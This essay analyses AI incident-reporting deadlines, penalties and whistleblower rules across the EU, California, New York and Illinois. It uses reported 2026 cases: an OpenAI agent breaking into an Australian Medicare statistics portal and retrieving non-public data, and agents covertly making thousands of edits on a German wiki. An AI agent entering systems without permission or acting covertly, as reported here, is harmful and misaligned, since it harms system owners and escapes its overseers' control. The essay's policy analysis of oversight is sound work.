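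Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) gives the deadline as 15 days, or two days for the most severe incidents. The accompanying voluntary code of practice sets a five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches.

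| Law and duty | Who must receive the report | Deadline | Maximum penalty | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, staff reports | Officers and directors | At least once a quarter | No set fine; staff can sue | 1 January 2026 |
| California SB 53, incidents | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, incidents | Office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 1 January 2027 |
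| Illinois SB 315, incidents | Emergency management agency and attorney general | 72 hours | $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315, audit | Public, agency and attorney general | 30 days after the company receives the report | As above | 1 January 2028 |
| EU AI Act, incidents | AI Office | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |

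The Illinois penalties and dates come from Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). New York and Illinois also copy California's 24-hour rule for imminent danger. Only the European fine is likely to worry a very large company, because it increases with the company's size.

The European code also goes further than the state laws on who inside a company is responsible. Under the code, signatories should assign separate responsibility for overseeing serious risks, managing them, supporting and monitoring that work, and providing independent assurance to the board. This division resembles the three lines model and would give a red team's finding a named owner.

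European whistleblower law is also broader than California's. Since August 2026 it has protected people, including contractors, who report breaches of the AI Act, though an employee in Dublin can rely on it more confidently than one in San Francisco. An employer must acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. The law can also protect someone who goes to the press, for instance if the authorities failed to act on an earlier report.

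A legal duty can lead a company to disclose information that it would not give on request. After the Hugging Face attack, two members of the US Congress asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases, and one of them, Pat Ryan, said the company refused to answer. The Commission confirmed in September that OpenAI had sent it a report about the agents that took over a German wiki, but the Commission would not say when. Nolan also quotes Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog the Midas Project, as saying that the American transparency laws would not have covered these events.

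### The Medicare breach, day by day

The Australian case shows where delays arise when a company has bad news to report to an outsider. Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

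Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released to parliament. The delay had three parts:

- For 54 days, until 12 August at the latest, OpenAI apparently did not know. Its security team found the breach while reviewing billions of test and training runs after the Hugging Face attack.
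- For at least another 29 days, OpenAI knew and did not tell Australia.
- For nine days after OpenAI's email of 10 September, the news moved through the government before reaching the prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute.

OpenAI sent the email, about a "security vulnerability", to an address that Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, keeps for security tips from the public. Staff opened it almost 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox, and spent the start of the next week confirming that the flaw existed. This was normal procedure for a possible weakness, but an AI agent had already exploited the flaw.

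OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October. "Our response here was not good enough," he said, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). One explanation he gave was that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. The other was that its staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and wanted to contact their technical counterparts, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

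Neither explanation suggests a cover-up, and both are natural for engineers. They are more useful to anyone designing an escalation rule for that reason, because well-meaning staff elsewhere will think the same way. Kwon agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach if OpenAI had not written, so the company did eventually volunteer information it could have withheld.

### Which law would have shortened the delay?

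SB 53, the only one of the three state laws then in force, would have helped only if the breach had been a critical safety incident, which it probably was not. Nobody died or was injured, the damage was far below $1 billion, and the public accounts do not describe the agent deceiving OpenAI in a way that made a catastrophe more likely.

If the definition had covered the breach and the deadlines had run from 12 August, California's 15 days would have ended on 27 August, two weeks before OpenAI's email. The 72 hours in New York and Illinois would have ended on 15 August, 26 days before the email. But the reports would have gone to American state officials. California's act lets its officials forward a report to the federal government and state agencies, and does not mention foreign governments.

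The European rules fit this case more closely. Under the code of practice, OpenAI would have had until 17 August to report a serious cybersecurity breach, though a breach of a few files of non-sensitive statistics might not count as serious. That report, too, would have gone to Brussels, not Canberra. It is therefore unclear whether any of these laws would have shortened Australia's wait.

A law aimed at this problem would require a developer to notify the owner of any system that its agents enter without permission, whether or not anyone suffers harm. The deadline would run from when the developer reasonably believes this has happened, as in New York. Each government would name an official to receive urgent notices. Such a law would produce many minor reports, though most recipients would presumably still rather know. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving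 its agents, according to Information Age.

A notification deadline would not have shortened the first 54 days of the delay, because it starts only when a company discovers an incident, and a developer that does not look for incidents cannot miss it. OpenAI now monitors training live, which addresses that part of the delay. Kwon told the inquiry that the company now also notifies affected parties before it fully understands what happened. It had just told New South Wales about a different breach within 48 hours. OpenAI said it would welcome compulsory reporting, which the Australian government is considering.

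### The right to warn

Some employees take warnings outside the company because they do not trust its internal channels, while others stay silent because a contract has made them afraid to use any channel. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI's exit agreements barred departing staff from ever criticising the company, and that people who refused to sign could lose shares they had already earned. Altman said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares and that the terms embarrassed him. The company dropped the terms and released most former staff from the ban.

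The next month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies not to enforce bans on criticism about risks, to support a culture of open criticism, and to create an anonymous route for raising concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. They also asked companies not to punish staff who went public after other routes had failed.

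SB 53 gives covered employees an anonymous way to report concerns to the directors. They may also report concerns to the attorney general, and a company cannot use a contract to stop them. The act creates no route to an independent organisation, and its AI provisions do not protect someone who goes to a newspaper.

### What anonymous employees can establish

In the wiki episode, outside evidence supported only part of an anonymous account. Unnamed OpenAI employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks about the agents on the German wiki, and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. Independent researchers counted more than 15,000 edits by AI agents, and about half the accounts used names that referred to OpenAI. The activity stopped abruptly after visitors linked to OpenAI web addresses came to the site. This evidence supports the claim that people at OpenAI knew, but it does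 not show that executives pressed anyone to stay silent. As Nolan reports it, OpenAI denied that its lawyers had done so, which does not fully answer a complaint about executives.

On 24 November 2026, the news site Axios reported a broader complaint in *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026). More than two dozen sources familiar with debates at Anthropic and OpenAI said unreleased models had become so powerful that many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely. Some wanted to keep them for internal use, and others wanted to stop training new ones. Several employees of frontier AI companies also said executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were.

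OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that it might slow down or hold back even at a cost, and that it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to add more security. Anthropic's example is better evidence than a general assurance, but neither reply addresses whether executives understand what their staff are telling them.

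With that many sources, the worry is unlikely to be one disgruntled person's invention. But Mills does not say how many employees complained about executives, which companies they worked for or how senior they were. Two dozen people could be most of a safety department or a small minority of it. Readers also cannot tell whether these employees had taken a specific finding to an executive, so they cannot tell whether leaders ignored warnings or never received them.

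Anthropic's alignment lead wrote publicly in September that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe", in response to his chief executive's essay calling for a slower pace. So at least some senior people can raise such concerns under their own names, and executives have said similar things. The executives may still underestimate the danger, or they may understand it and give in to competition. An outsider would need to know what they did with particular findings to tell which.

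An anonymous source could help most by describing events that others can check, such as the date of a test result, the job of the person who received it and what that person decided. From 2027, California's attorney general must publish an anonymized yearly report on the employee reports his office has reviewed. It will show whether staff are taking such details to the state, but won't count warnings that stayed in a company's internal channel.
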